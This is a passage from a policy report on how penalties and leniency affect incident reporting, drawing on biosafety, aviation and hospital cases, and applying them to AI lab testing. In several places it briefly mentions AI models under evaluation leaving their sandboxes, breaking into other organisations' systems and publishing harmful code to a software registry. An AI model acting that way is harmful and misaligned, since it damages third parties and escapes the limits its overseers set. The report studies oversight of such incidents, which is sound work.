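Registered institutions submitted 83 of the 273 release reports. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that test patient samples. A technician there may handle a sample on an open bench for hours before anyone learns that it contains a dangerous bacterium. Unregistered laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release. People who plan to work with dangerous agents and have a responsible official seem to expose far fewer colleagues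 than people who encounter the agents by accident.

A government memo in Judicial Watch's *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2022) lists 193 releases, eight losses and no thefts for 2018. Reported releases therefore rose by about 41% in six years. Hospitals may be identifying more dangerous samples, or laboratories may be reporting small accidents that they used to ignore, so the rise doesn't show that containment got worse. The statistics count only reported incidents, so a lab that reported nothing would appear to have had no accidents.

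Enforcement is fairly gentle. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one institution for a possible fine over its inventory and records. The anonymous hotlines have received at most five reports a year since 2015, which is very few for almost 9,000 people. There may be little to report, or staff may not trust the hotlines.

Losses get a tougher response, because the program reports every one to the FBI. Of the nine losses in 2024, one was later recovered by the laboratory and the other eight were record-keeping errors, such as a scientist using up a sample without updating the inventory. Most people who report a missing vial have probably made a similar error, but they know that the FBI will hear about it.

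### Canada's reports on causes

Canada puts more emphasis on learning from accidents. The Public Health Agency of Canada launched a national notification system in December 2015 and publishes an analysis of exposures every year. Licensed laboratories must report to the system.

The analyses look at how each exposure happened and why. According to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, past reports have often found problems with procedures, sharp objects and protective equipment. Frequent root causes include poor standard operating procedures and human factors. A laboratory manager can use these findings to check whether staff have clear instructions for handling needles. The American annual report is less useful for this because it gives examples of what can cause a release but doesn't count how many releases each cause led to.

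AI labs would probably learn more from the Canadian format. If a yearly report counted how many incidents began with a shared server, an open internet connection or a dismissed alert, every lab would know what to check first. But the Canadian reports don't show that people admit more of their accidents when the results are used for learning. Comparing the two countries' totals wouldn't answer this either, because they count different events involving different lists of agents.

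### Thomas Butler and the missing plague vials

In January 2003, Thomas Butler, a well-known plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told the university's safety staff that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States little more than a year earlier, and dozens of FBI agents arrived in Lubbock to look for the vials.

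After long questioning, Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials. The FBI arrested him for lying when he said they were missing. He later withdrew the statement and said agents had misled him into signing it. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges against Butler. Some concerned the vials and other plague samples, but many concerned payments from drug companies for clinical trials, which prosecutors said he had diverted from the university. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials and of most of the other plague charges. It convicted him on 47 counts, 44 about money and three about a package of plague samples that he had sent to Tanzania without the right licence and labelling. He received a two-year prison sentence.

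Butler's report of missing vials started the investigation, although he did not go to prison for making it. Without the report, the FBI would probably never have looked at his contracts or his parcels. A scientist who has just miscounted their samples may therefore still worry about reporting it, especially if their own paperwork is imperfect.

Many scientists drew that conclusion at the time. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the Attorney General in an August 2003 letter that the case could discourage researchers from working on defences against bioterrorism. Other supporters of Butler argued that the next person to find a vial missing would keep quiet. These claims are separate, because a scientist who gives up plague research has no missing vials to report, while one who continues and hides a loss endangers other people.

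### Texas A&M's unreported infection

Three years later, another Texas university did keep quiet about an infection. In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M was exposed to *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long fever, while cleaning a chamber used to infect animals. Doctors diagnosed her infection that April. The university should have told the CDC immediately, but did so only in April 2007, after a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, demanded its records under the state's public information law. The university had also failed to report that several other workers showed signs of exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

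The CDC suspended all of Texas A&M's select agent work in June 2007. In February 2008, the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty in the program's history.

Butler's case suggests that a scientist can ruin their career by reporting an incident, while Texas A&M's suggests that an institution can lose its research programme by hiding one. Butler bore the consequences personally, but at Texas A&M the university bore them. An employee who compared the two cases might reasonably decide that reporting an incident was dangerous for them and that staying silent was mainly dangerous for their employer. If so, a larger fine for the institution would do little to change that employee's mind unless managers passed the pressure on.

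Outsiders also caught Texas A&M. A duty to report is weak if only the people who would suffer from reporting an incident know about it. OpenAI's case was similar in one respect, since Hugging Face had announced its break-in before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

### Whether reporting changed

No data show that scientists reported less after Butler's prosecution. The select agent regulations took effect in February 2003, a few weeks after he reported the vials, so there is no earlier series of reports to compare with. The belief that his case made people hide losses is based on plausible testimony from people who knew the field, but most of them were defending a colleague and predicting how others would behave.

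Reports of thefts, losses and releases grew from roughly 20 in 2004 to more than 250 in 2010. Some of the increase probably came from institutions that had seen what happened to Texas A&M and wanted to avoid it. But the program was also new, laboratories were still learning what they had to report, and officials were explaining the rules more clearly. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

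The increase makes it hard to believe that Butler's prosecution silenced the field for years. But it may have made individual scientists more reluctant to admit that a vial had gone missing, even if laboratories reported far more spills and needle injuries, which rarely bring in the police. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, told a House hearing in October 2007 that the government needed to identify and remove barriers to reporting.

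### The new American rules of 2026

New US rules on the most dangerous biological research put more duties on named people. An executive order of 5 May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist vaccines. The order also asked for a replacement policy within 120 days. That policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

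The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that might turn out to be dangerous can still get funding if an independent federal panel concludes that it falls outside the ban. Before applying for funding, a principal investigator must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. The panel can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which the investigator says the project falls into neither.

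The institution must also name a person as its official contact for this kind of research. This person certifies that applications are accurate and truthful. The institution must also set up a review group of at least five people, none with a conflict of interest, to check each year that investigators are following their plans for reducing risk.

If an experiment may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the institution's contact, the review group and the funding agency within 24 hours. This is probably the clearest stopping rule in any of the systems compared here. An AI lab could adopt it almost unchanged, with a test lead in place of the investigator and a model acting outside its sandbox as the trigger.

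The penalties are a less suitable model for AI labs. Investigators and institutions can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The same maximum applies whether they deliberately make a false statement or fail, even through an honest oversight, "to recognize and report" dangerous research that they didn't anticipate. The policy also doesn't promise leniency to investigators who report late but voluntarily, so someone who realises in March that they should have reported a January experiment might conclude that it's safest to say nothing.

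Microbiologists have mostly objected to the ban itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that broad definitions could stop research needed for future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer the government to invest in safer facilities and training.

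The policy set a mid-November deadline for agencies to issue guidance and gives institutions until mid-January 2027 to appoint their contacts and review groups. It leaves the select agent rules in place. However, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the NIH Guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards in the research the agency supports. Consultation on the draft closed on 19 October. Under the draft, a senior representative of each institution would sign a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years.

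Both the July policy and the NIH draft depend mainly on the threat of withdrawing research grants, which would have little effect on an AI company funded by investors and sales. Government contracts might give officials more leverage. The July policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks, and warns that those that don't may find it harder to win federal contracts later.

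## How could the threat of a personal penalty change what people do?

A scientist who finds a vial missing, or a test lead who notices strange traffic in an old log, may be the only person who knows about it. Economists have a simple model of how a penalty affects what that person does next. The model assumes the person cares only about the penalty, which is true of few real people, but economists can use it to explain fairly precisely how a rule meant to make people careful can also make them keep quiet.

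### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic theory of law enforcement. The choice depends on three numbers. The first, p, is the chance that the authorities find out about an incident nobody reported. The second, s, is the penalty for someone who concealed it, and the third, r, is the penalty for someone who reported it. Staying silent costs p × s on average, so the person reports if

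r < p × s

Suppose the penalty for staying silent and being found out, s, is 100, which might stand for £100,000 or for a mixture of a fine and a damaged career. If the chance of being found out, p, is 0.05, the expected penalty for silence is 5, and the person reports only if the penalty after reporting, r, is below 5. If p is 0.6, the expected penalty for silence is 60, and the person reports if r is below 60. Even a rule that halves the penalty for people who come forward (r = 50) would get no reports in the first case.

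This leniency need not make people careless. If r is just under 5, someone about to start a test expects a penalty of about 5 for an incident whether they report it or not, so they have almost the same reason to prevent it as before. Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from reporting. The authorities spend less on detection, and the person faces a certain penalty instead of a gamble. Someone who dislikes gambling might accept an r of 6 or 7 to avoid a small chance of losing 100.

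Other people ignore small risks. Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, rebuild the theory of deterrence on evidence from psychology. They argue that people who stand to profit from misconduct tend to disregard a low probability of punishment unless something keeps reminding them of it. Raising s to 1,000 would in theory lift the limit on r to 50, but it would have little effect on someone who already treats a 5% chance as zero. A higher p is therefore likely to achieve more than a higher s.

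### The chance of being found out

The 2026 incidents suggest that p varies a lot. Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion into its systems, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. These cases are too few to give a reliable estimate, and they probably make p look higher than it is, because undiscovered incidents aren't counted.

A victim who notices a problem may still not know who caused it. The software registry's own security systems removed the harmful code that Claude Mythos 5 had published, and Anthropic later told the registry about the incident. For an individual, p is the product of several chances. If there is a 50% chance that the victim notices, a 50% chance that someone then traces the attack to the lab, and a 20% chance that an investigator then identifies the person who made the bad decision, p is 0.05.

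Keeping logs and having outsiders audit them can raise p a great deal. An auditor who regularly reads a sample of the logs can find an incident even when the victim never notices it. A record of who approved each test makes it easier to identify the right person. Anthropic was able to discover in August that a model had broken into someone's systems in January because the company still had the transcripts.

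But people who fear a penalty also have a reason not to keep records. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) mentions Princeton Newport, an American trading firm whose own records and taped phone calls gave the government evidence against it. Another firm might respond by taping fewer calls. So a test lead shouldn't be able to decide which logs to keep. For the threat to deter staff, they also have to believe that somebody reads the logs. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a broker who knows calls are taped may still doubt that anyone will listen to them.

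Audits also give a regulator more room to be strict. At p = 0.05, the regulator has to offer something close to immunity to people who report. At p = 0.6, it can impose a substantial penalty on them and still expect them to report the incident.

### Why a penalty can stop people looking

A penalty affects how much care people take, how hard they look for past incidents, whether they report incidents, and how much testing they do. The effect on care is the intended one, since a test lead who faces a heavier penalty has more reason to check the sandbox before starting.

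The threat of a penalty can discourage people from looking for problems. Arlen (1994) developed this argument for companies in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with a company that is liable for every wrong its staff commit.

| | Company doesn't monitor | Company monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongs that staff commit | 5 | 3 |
| Chance that each one comes to light | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
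| Fines the company expects to pay | 1 | 1.5, plus the cost of monitoring |

Monitoring prevents two out of five wrongs, but the company pays for more of the rest. A bigger fine doesn't help, because it makes monitoring even more expensive compared with not monitoring.

The example concerns deliberate misconduct such as fraud, which monitoring deters some people from committing. Evaluation incidents are mostly accidents, and reading old transcripts can't prevent accidents that have already happened. It may help prevent the next one, but a test lead who thinks mainly about their own penalty could have even less reason to read them than the company in the example has to monitor.

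Suppose r is 4 and p is 0.05, and that anyone who knows about an incident will report it. A test lead thinks there is a 10% chance that some old transcripts contain one. Reading them carries an expected penalty of 0.4 (10% of 4) and takes weeks of work. If the lead leaves them unread, nobody can accuse them of concealment, only of having had an incident in their area. If the penalty for that is 20, the expected penalty for not reading is 0.1 (10% × 5% × 20), so the lead is better off not reading. Even with full immunity for reporting, weeks of reading would reduce the lead's expected penalty by only 0.1.

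A better rule might penalise the failure to monitor. Arlen and Kraakman recommend a duty to monitor, under which a company that monitors properly pays a reduced fine when its staff do wrong. The reduced fine would still be large enough to give the company a reason to prevent wrongdoing and limit risky activity. They illustrate the duty with a simpler rule, under which a company that monitors pays no fine. In that example, if the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, a company that monitors pays half as much as one that doesn't. A regulator could also check whether a lab had carried out its quarterly review, even if the regulator didn't know whether there had been any incidents.

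The hard part is deciding how much searching is enough. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in, and the company later reviewed far more transcripts. A regulator writing a rule in July might well have required something like that first search. Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly specified duty produces some monitoring, while automatic liability may produce none. That seems a good reason to accept an imperfect rule, since even the first search found three incidents.

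### Fewer tests, or easier ones

Economists usually want companies to do less of a harmful activity. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a factory that produces hazardous waste. If the factory pays for all the damage, its prices rise and customers buy its product only when it is worth the full cost to them.

Much of the benefit of an AI test goes to the public, which would otherwise get a model whose dangers nobody had measured. The test lead bears the penalty for an incident but doesn't receive that benefit. Suppose each difficult hacking test has a 2% chance of causing an incident, which would bring the lead a penalty of 50 units. Running twenty tests would then bring an average penalty of 20 units. To reduce it, the lead might run only five tests, leave the safety filters on or choose simpler tasks. There would be fewer incidents, but the lab would know less about the model it was about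 to release.

Cutting some tests would do little harm. For example, OpenAI could probably have dropped many of the ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had ever solved. But someone trying to avoid a penalty would drop the riskiest tests, which may be the most informative.

The reasonable-steps standard reduces this problem. A lead who prepares properly should face no penalty, whether they run five tests or fifty. But they still have to trust the investigators to recognise proper preparation. Arlen and Kraakman note that uncertain legal standards can distort behaviour even when courts are right on average, so a nervous lead might still avoid the hardest tests.

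### Penalising the company or the person

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked whether punishing employees is necessary when their company is already liable. The case for penalising only the company is fairly strong. A company that expects to pay for incidents can discipline its own staff through pay, promotion and dismissal, and it usually knows who did what better than a regulator does. It can also afford safeguards that a test lead can't, such as a separate network for dangerous tests.

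To deter people, a fine has to make up for the incidents that nobody discovers, so in the standard theory it should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. An incident that does $1 million of damage and has a 5% chance of being discovered would need a fine of $20 million. Few employees could pay that, which is one reason Arlen and Kraakman think individual liability often isn't enough on its own. They also note that employers end up paying for their staff's liability for accidents, through higher wages or reimbursement. Employers would find it harder to compensate someone for a ban from their profession.

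A fine that is too small won't deter a company. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a rich lab could treat the occasional fine as a normal cost of testing. Raising the cap would fix this without penalising any individual.

Other failures are harder to fix with a bigger fine. A manager under pressure to release a model this month may benefit immediately, while the company pays the fine years later. Arlen and Kornhauser explain that the threat of dismissal does little to deter people who expect to change jobs before the problem comes out, or who fear being sacked for missing their targets. Companies may also be too forgiving of their leaders, because owners who run a company are unlikely to punish themselves and senior managers may protect one another. If OpenAI's executives did put release dates ahead of better monitoring, they would be unlikely to penalise that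 decision themselves, and a fine on the company might not affect them at all. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) criticised corporate fines for hurting people who had done nothing wrong, and favoured penalising the individual decision-maker as well.

Arlen and Kornhauser also think individual wrongdoers should face penalties, but they oppose automatically punishing supervisors for whatever their staff do. No single manager controls pay, deadlines, staffing and daily work, so each would be punished partly for other people's choices. Managers would demand higher salaries for taking that risk and spend too much of the company's money protecting themselves.

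They even doubt that courts could judge whether senior managers had acted reasonably, because so many decisions depend on one another. This is a serious objection to the reasonable-steps test, especially when the charge is broad, such as failing to create a careful culture. A narrow decision is easier to judge. The PRA could examine whether TSB's chief information officer had questioned a supplier's assurances, and an investigator could ask what OpenAI's managers knew when someone approved the restart on 7 July.

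Arlen and Kraakman describe a proposal by Polinsky and Shavell to make the company liable for all the harm but penalise employees only for negligence. This seems a sensible division for AI testing. The company would pay for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, while a careful test lead would have less to fear from a difficult test. But the company would still need a reason to look for old incidents, such as a lower fine for labs that do, and a separate rule might have to stop it from testing less to avoid liability.

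### Pride, shame, loyalty and doubt

People sometimes report incidents that the simple model predicts they would hide. Anthropic told two organisations about break-ins that neither had noticed, which a company that cared only about penalties might not have done. OpenAI's disclosure had drawn attention to the whole industry, so Anthropic may have thought the incidents would come out anyway. But professional pride can also lead people to report when it's against their interests. Arlen and Kornhauser cite evidence that people want to see themselves as ethical and want others to see them that way.

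Shame is less reliably helpful, because fear of public embarrassment may make a test lead more careful but also discourages reporting. If the lead finds the embarrassment as bad as a penalty of 30, then r is effectively 30 even when the official penalty is zero. The lead then stays silent at p = 0.05 but reports at p = 0.6. Loyalty can also discourage reporting, because a report often exposes a colleague's mistake as well.

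Arlen and Kornhauser add that when several people contribute to a violation, each may decide that somebody else was responsible. They argue that regular public penalties against individuals counteract this. Their article is about deliberate misconduct, so the argument may be weaker for accidents. Naming the responsible person before a test might have some of the same effect without punishing anybody.

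The model also assumes that people know when an incident has happened. If p is 0.6, s is 100 and r is 20, reporting a definite incident lowers the person's expected penalty by 40. If they think there is only a 10% chance that the activity counts as an incident, reporting lowers it by 4, and stopping an expensive test over a false alarm could easily be worse for them than that. If OpenAI's on-call staff didn't think they were looking at an incident on 27 June, the threat of a heavier penalty for hiding one would probably have made no difference.

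## What happened to reporting where individuals were punished or protected?

If the economists' model is right, people should report more of their mistakes when they expect a lighter penalty for reporting them than for hiding them. Authorities in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have tried both leniency and punishment. Most of the evidence on the results comes from counts of reports, which are hard to interpret because they can rise when people become more candid or when more things go wrong.

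### How American pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hill on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to this failure to share information.

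The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to it. The reports therefore go to NASA, which has no power over licences, although the FAA pays for the reporting system.

Suppose a pilot climbs above the altitude that a controller has assigned to her. She sends NASA an account of what happened, and NASA removes her name and returns a dated slip. If the FAA finds out some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if:

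- her mistake was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years
- she filed her report within ten days.

Martin, a lawyer who advises pilots, says the ten days start when the pilot knew or should have known about the problem. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The FAA may not use any other report to penalise someone.

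AOPA notes that pilots often file in order to get the waiver. Filing takes almost no effort, and it protects them if a controller or another pilot has noticed the mistake. But a pilot who is sure nobody noticed gains little by filing, so the system may miss some of the best-hidden mistakes.

Pilots and other aviation staff now send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year. They trust the system enough to use it, but no comparable count exists from before it began, so the total can't show how many would have kept quiet without the waiver. The total is also a poor measure of how safe flying is, because reporting is voluntary.

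### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark's experience is closer to a before-and-after test. In 1997, freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal what pilots and others had written in their reports. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007). In 2000, the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association described on national television what stopped his members from reporting. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001.

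The new law made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and from discipline by their employer, except in cases involving an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who fails to report can be fined, and an official who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offence. The employer can still retrain a controller or move them to other work, but only for safety reasons.

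Reporting rose under Denmark's non-punitive system. Denmark gave the early results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for a conference of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. Reports of operational problems, the kind that pilots had filed under the old system, rose by more than 75% over two years. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, so people kept reporting after the system was no longer new.

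After the change, Danish controllers' reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, gives a more dramatic figure for all reports, a 65-fold increase from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after. These totals aren't comparable, because the 15 were all losses of separation, while the 980 included many less serious events. Controllers now also had to report equipment failures and small departures from procedure, for example.

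Greater candour is probably a better explanation for the rise than a real increase in near misses, because European air traffic fell after the attacks of September 2001. It's harder to say what made controllers more candid, because Parliament had introduced immunity, confidentiality and a fine for failing to report at the same time. The controllers' employer also briefed its staff at length, let them report electronically and set up a department of investigators who told them what had come of their reports.

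### Prosecution and publicity

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly at fault but did not punish them. Dutch controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports, according to Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, as reported by Moxon in the magazine Flight International.

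That figure needs some caution because Eurocontrol was campaigning for laws to protect controllers and gave a percentage without the underlying counts. But the head of the Dutch air traffic service, who was in a position to know, also said that his organization was still suffering from the prosecution.

Denmark's reports halved at about the same time, apparently without a prosecution. Danish pilots and controllers had learned that journalists could read their reports, and their employers complained to the regulator. If both figures are roughly right, publicity can discourage reporting about as much as a criminal trial. A promise not to punish lab staff may therefore achieve little if their names and mistakes are likely to appear in the press.

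### Just culture and blameless reviews

Aviation specialists call the compromise between punishing everyone and punishing no one a just culture. It spares honest mistakes but not recklessness or concealment. Someone has to decide which kind of conduct occurred, and GAIN Working Group E reproduces questions from the psychologist James Reason for that purpose. An investigator asks whether the person meant to do what they did, was drunk or on drugs, or knowingly broke a safety procedure, and whether that procedure was workable.

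The investigator also applies a substitution test by asking whether a colleague with similar training would have behaved differently with the information available at the time. If the colleague probably wouldn't have, blaming the person makes little sense. OpenAI's on-call staff might well pass this test for the advice they gave on 27 June, but an investigator would have to ask other people who do the same job to find out.

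Organisations differ in which mistakes they punish. New Zealand's aviation regulator chose to act only against recklessness, not ordinary negligence. But the country's law still made carelessness an offence, and the regulator believed this was why many people hesitated to report. Alaska Airlines generally did not discipline employees for a mistake unless they had deliberately disregarded safety, taken more than 24 hours to report the mistake without a good reason, or left out important details.

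The Alaska policy also allowed managers to discipline someone for a series of careless errors, which it defined as "anything over one." This was a weakness, because an employee who had already reported one mistake might hesitate to report another.

Managers may also believe they have a just culture when their staff disagree. Paylor (2007) contrasts British air traffic control, where non-punitive reporting is central to safety management, with America, where a senior FAA official praised his organisation's very strong safety culture but a safety specialist at the controllers' union said the agency practised "a blame and punishment culture."

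Software companies have adapted some of these ideas in the blameless review, which John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised in 2012. Engineers who were involved in a failure describe what they did and what they knew at each moment, and the company promises not to punish them for it. The review should end with changes to the system, such as an extra check before a risky command.

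A blameless review is narrower than a just culture because it describes how one inquiry works and leaves open what happens to someone who acted recklessly. A company can run blameless reviews and still discipline people through a separate process, preferably with different staff. GAIN Working Group E recommends that kind of separation, and the American system has a similar one, in which NASA reads the reports and the FAA handles enforcement. Some companies have only the blameless review, so nobody there may ever have to explain a bad decision.

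### A named executive and a protected channel

American airlines have also had to designate an accountable executive since 2018. This person has final authority over the airline's operations, controls the money and staff those operations need, and remains ultimately responsible for safety even when delegating tasks. The same federal rules require airlines to run a confidential system for employees to report hazards. In 2024 the FAA added that employees must be able to use the system without fear of reprisal, and extended the rules to charter operators and some manufacturers.

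Similarly, the EU requires each airline to appoint an accountable manager, and a separate 2014 regulation protects people who report incidents, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

The aviation rules show that a regulator can require a company to name the person who answers for safety and also protect junior staff who report mistakes. This makes practical sense because a report about worn-out equipment is more useful if it reaches somebody who can pay for a replacement. But the accountable executive isn't automatically fined when something goes wrong, so the rules don't show that staff would stay as open if their boss faced a large personal penalty each time they reported something.

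### Why better hospital units recorded more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, tested whether well-run hospital units made fewer medication errors, and found that units with better leadership recorded more of them. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper of the same name.

Edmondson studied drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators read charts, visited the units and collected confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors and near misses per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. The study also surveyed 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units. Units where staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Another researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the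 survey answers, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The more open units mostly had higher recorded error rates.

Edmondson's explanation is that staff in the open units were more willing to reveal their errors. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 10% of them, while another makes 10 and reports 60%. The records would show two errors in the first unit and six in the second, so the safer unit would look three times as dangerous.

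Another of her results supports this explanation. Errors that were known only because somebody volunteered them were strongly correlated with good coaching (0.79). For errors that investigators also found in the charts, the correlation was much weaker (0.31) and could easily have been chance. If good managers had caused more errors, the charts should have shown the same strong correlation.

Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that a nurse in one of the punitive units felt like a naughty toddler after making a mistake, while nurse managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with the staff.

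Still, the study covered only eight units, and Edmondson wrote that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected. The study is also weaker evidence about punishment than people sometimes assume. Staff answers about whether mistakes were held against them correlated only moderately with recorded errors (0.44), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

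Later data also suggest that raw report counts are a poor measure of safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found no significant link between how much an English hospital reported and its death rate. A regulator that ranked AI labs by their number of reported incidents could therefore penalise the most honest ones.

### Trials of non-punitive reporting in clinics

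*Sustainability of Ambulatory Safety Event Reporting Improvement After Intervention Discontinuation* (Clegg, West and Anderson, 2018) is the best-controlled study here. It covers 24 American clinics over five years. In six of them, staff attended a one-hour session on what to report and received a one-page anonymous form, which used the phrase "safety event" to avoid the word "error". Each month they also heard what their clinic had reported and how it compared with the others. The other 18 clinics carried on as before.

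| Period | Reports per 10,000 patient visits in the six clinics |
|---|---|
| 15 months before | 1.3 |
| 15 months with the form and monthly feedback | 12.0 |
| 30 months after the feedback stopped | 3.2 |

Reporting in the 18 comparison clinics did not change significantly, so a general trend can't explain the ninefold rise. It's also very unlikely that actual mistakes suddenly rose ninefold in just those six clinics. But the researchers chose clinics that seemed likely to cooperate, so less willing clinics might have responded less.

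After the feedback ended, reporting fell sharply and was back to its original level within 16 months. The researchers knew of no other change. The clinics' parent group had already favoured a non-punitive approach before the study began, so a promise not to punish people was not enough to produce many reports. Staff also seem to have needed regular evidence that somebody was reading their reports.

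In other studies, the effect of leniency is hard to separate from that of convenience. In *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*, doctors in an emergency department reported far more errors after getting a non-punitive system that was also web-based and easier to use. Any of these changes could have caused the increase.

Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, note that nurses fear punishment and doubt that a report will change anything. They describe a randomised trial of 20 nursing units, which should give better evidence on training and feedback. The trial doesn't vary penalties, so it won't settle whether leniency increases reporting.

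### RaDonda Vaught and Hadiza Bawa-Garba

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, overrode the safeguards on an electronic drug cabinet and took out a paralysing agent instead of a sedative. She gave it to a patient, who died. Vaught reported her mistake at once. The hospital fired her about a week later. It did not tell state or federal regulators about the error, and they learned of it from an anonymous tip the following year.

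In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that she was sentenced to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital. Vaught and Thomas Butler, who reported his missing plague vials, both suffered far more than the people around them who had disclosed less.

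Nursing organisations immediately predicted that the verdict would lead others to hide their mistakes. AACN (2022), which represents critical-care nurses, warned that it would harm "timely and honest reporting." Few researchers have tested this prediction. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with eight nurses at one hospital in the months after the verdict. The nurses thought that colleagues might stop reporting errors or shift the blame. Some had faced discipline over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet.

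The nurses also described practising more defensively. Some stopped accepting doctors' spoken orders and waited for written ones, even if the patient had to wait. Test leads might respond similarly to a prosecution, for example by demanding written approval for steps they used to take on their own judgement.

Eight interviews can show that the fear was real, but not that reporting fell. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) adds that nurses feared being blamed for system failures even before the verdict, so the case may have mainly intensified an existing fear.

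Pennsylvania has the country's largest collection of patient safety reports, so its figures offer a crude check on the verdict's effect. Its hospitals and clinics submitted about 11% fewer reports in 2022, the year of the verdict, than in 2021. But three facilities accounted for more than half of the fall, so it doesn't look like a statewide change in nurses' willingness to report. *Patient Safety Trends in 2023* (Kepner and Jones, 2024) puts the 2023 total at 287,997, almost the same as in 2021. If the verdict did make Pennsylvania's nurses report less, the effect was too small or too brief to show in the totals.

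The 2023 figures also include a 20.6% rise in serious events, which is hard to explain only by staff being more willing to report. A serious event such as an unplanned second operation leaves records, so staff probably reported most of these events already. The rise more likely means that more patients were harmed or that hospitals classified events differently.

The British case doctors cite most often is that of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in Leicester. In 2011, six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis on a day when her ward was short of senior doctors and its computer system had failed. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and she received a suspended prison sentence. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had her struck off in January 2018, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August.

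British trainee doctors have to write reflections on their work, including their mistakes, and many came to believe that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's reflections against her. Her defence organisation said that her training portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury, but the belief persisted. One trainee quoted in *‘I feel many of my reflections are forced’* concluded that "certain reflections should be edited." A survey of hospital trainees, *Factors Affecting Engagement With Portfolio-Based Reflection Among Internal Medicine Trainees*, found a statistically significant link between legal worries and how trainees approached written reflection. It suggests the Bawa-Garba case as the likely reason but did not test this. Reflections are also separate from incident reports, so a trainee who writes blandly in a portfolio might still report a drug error.

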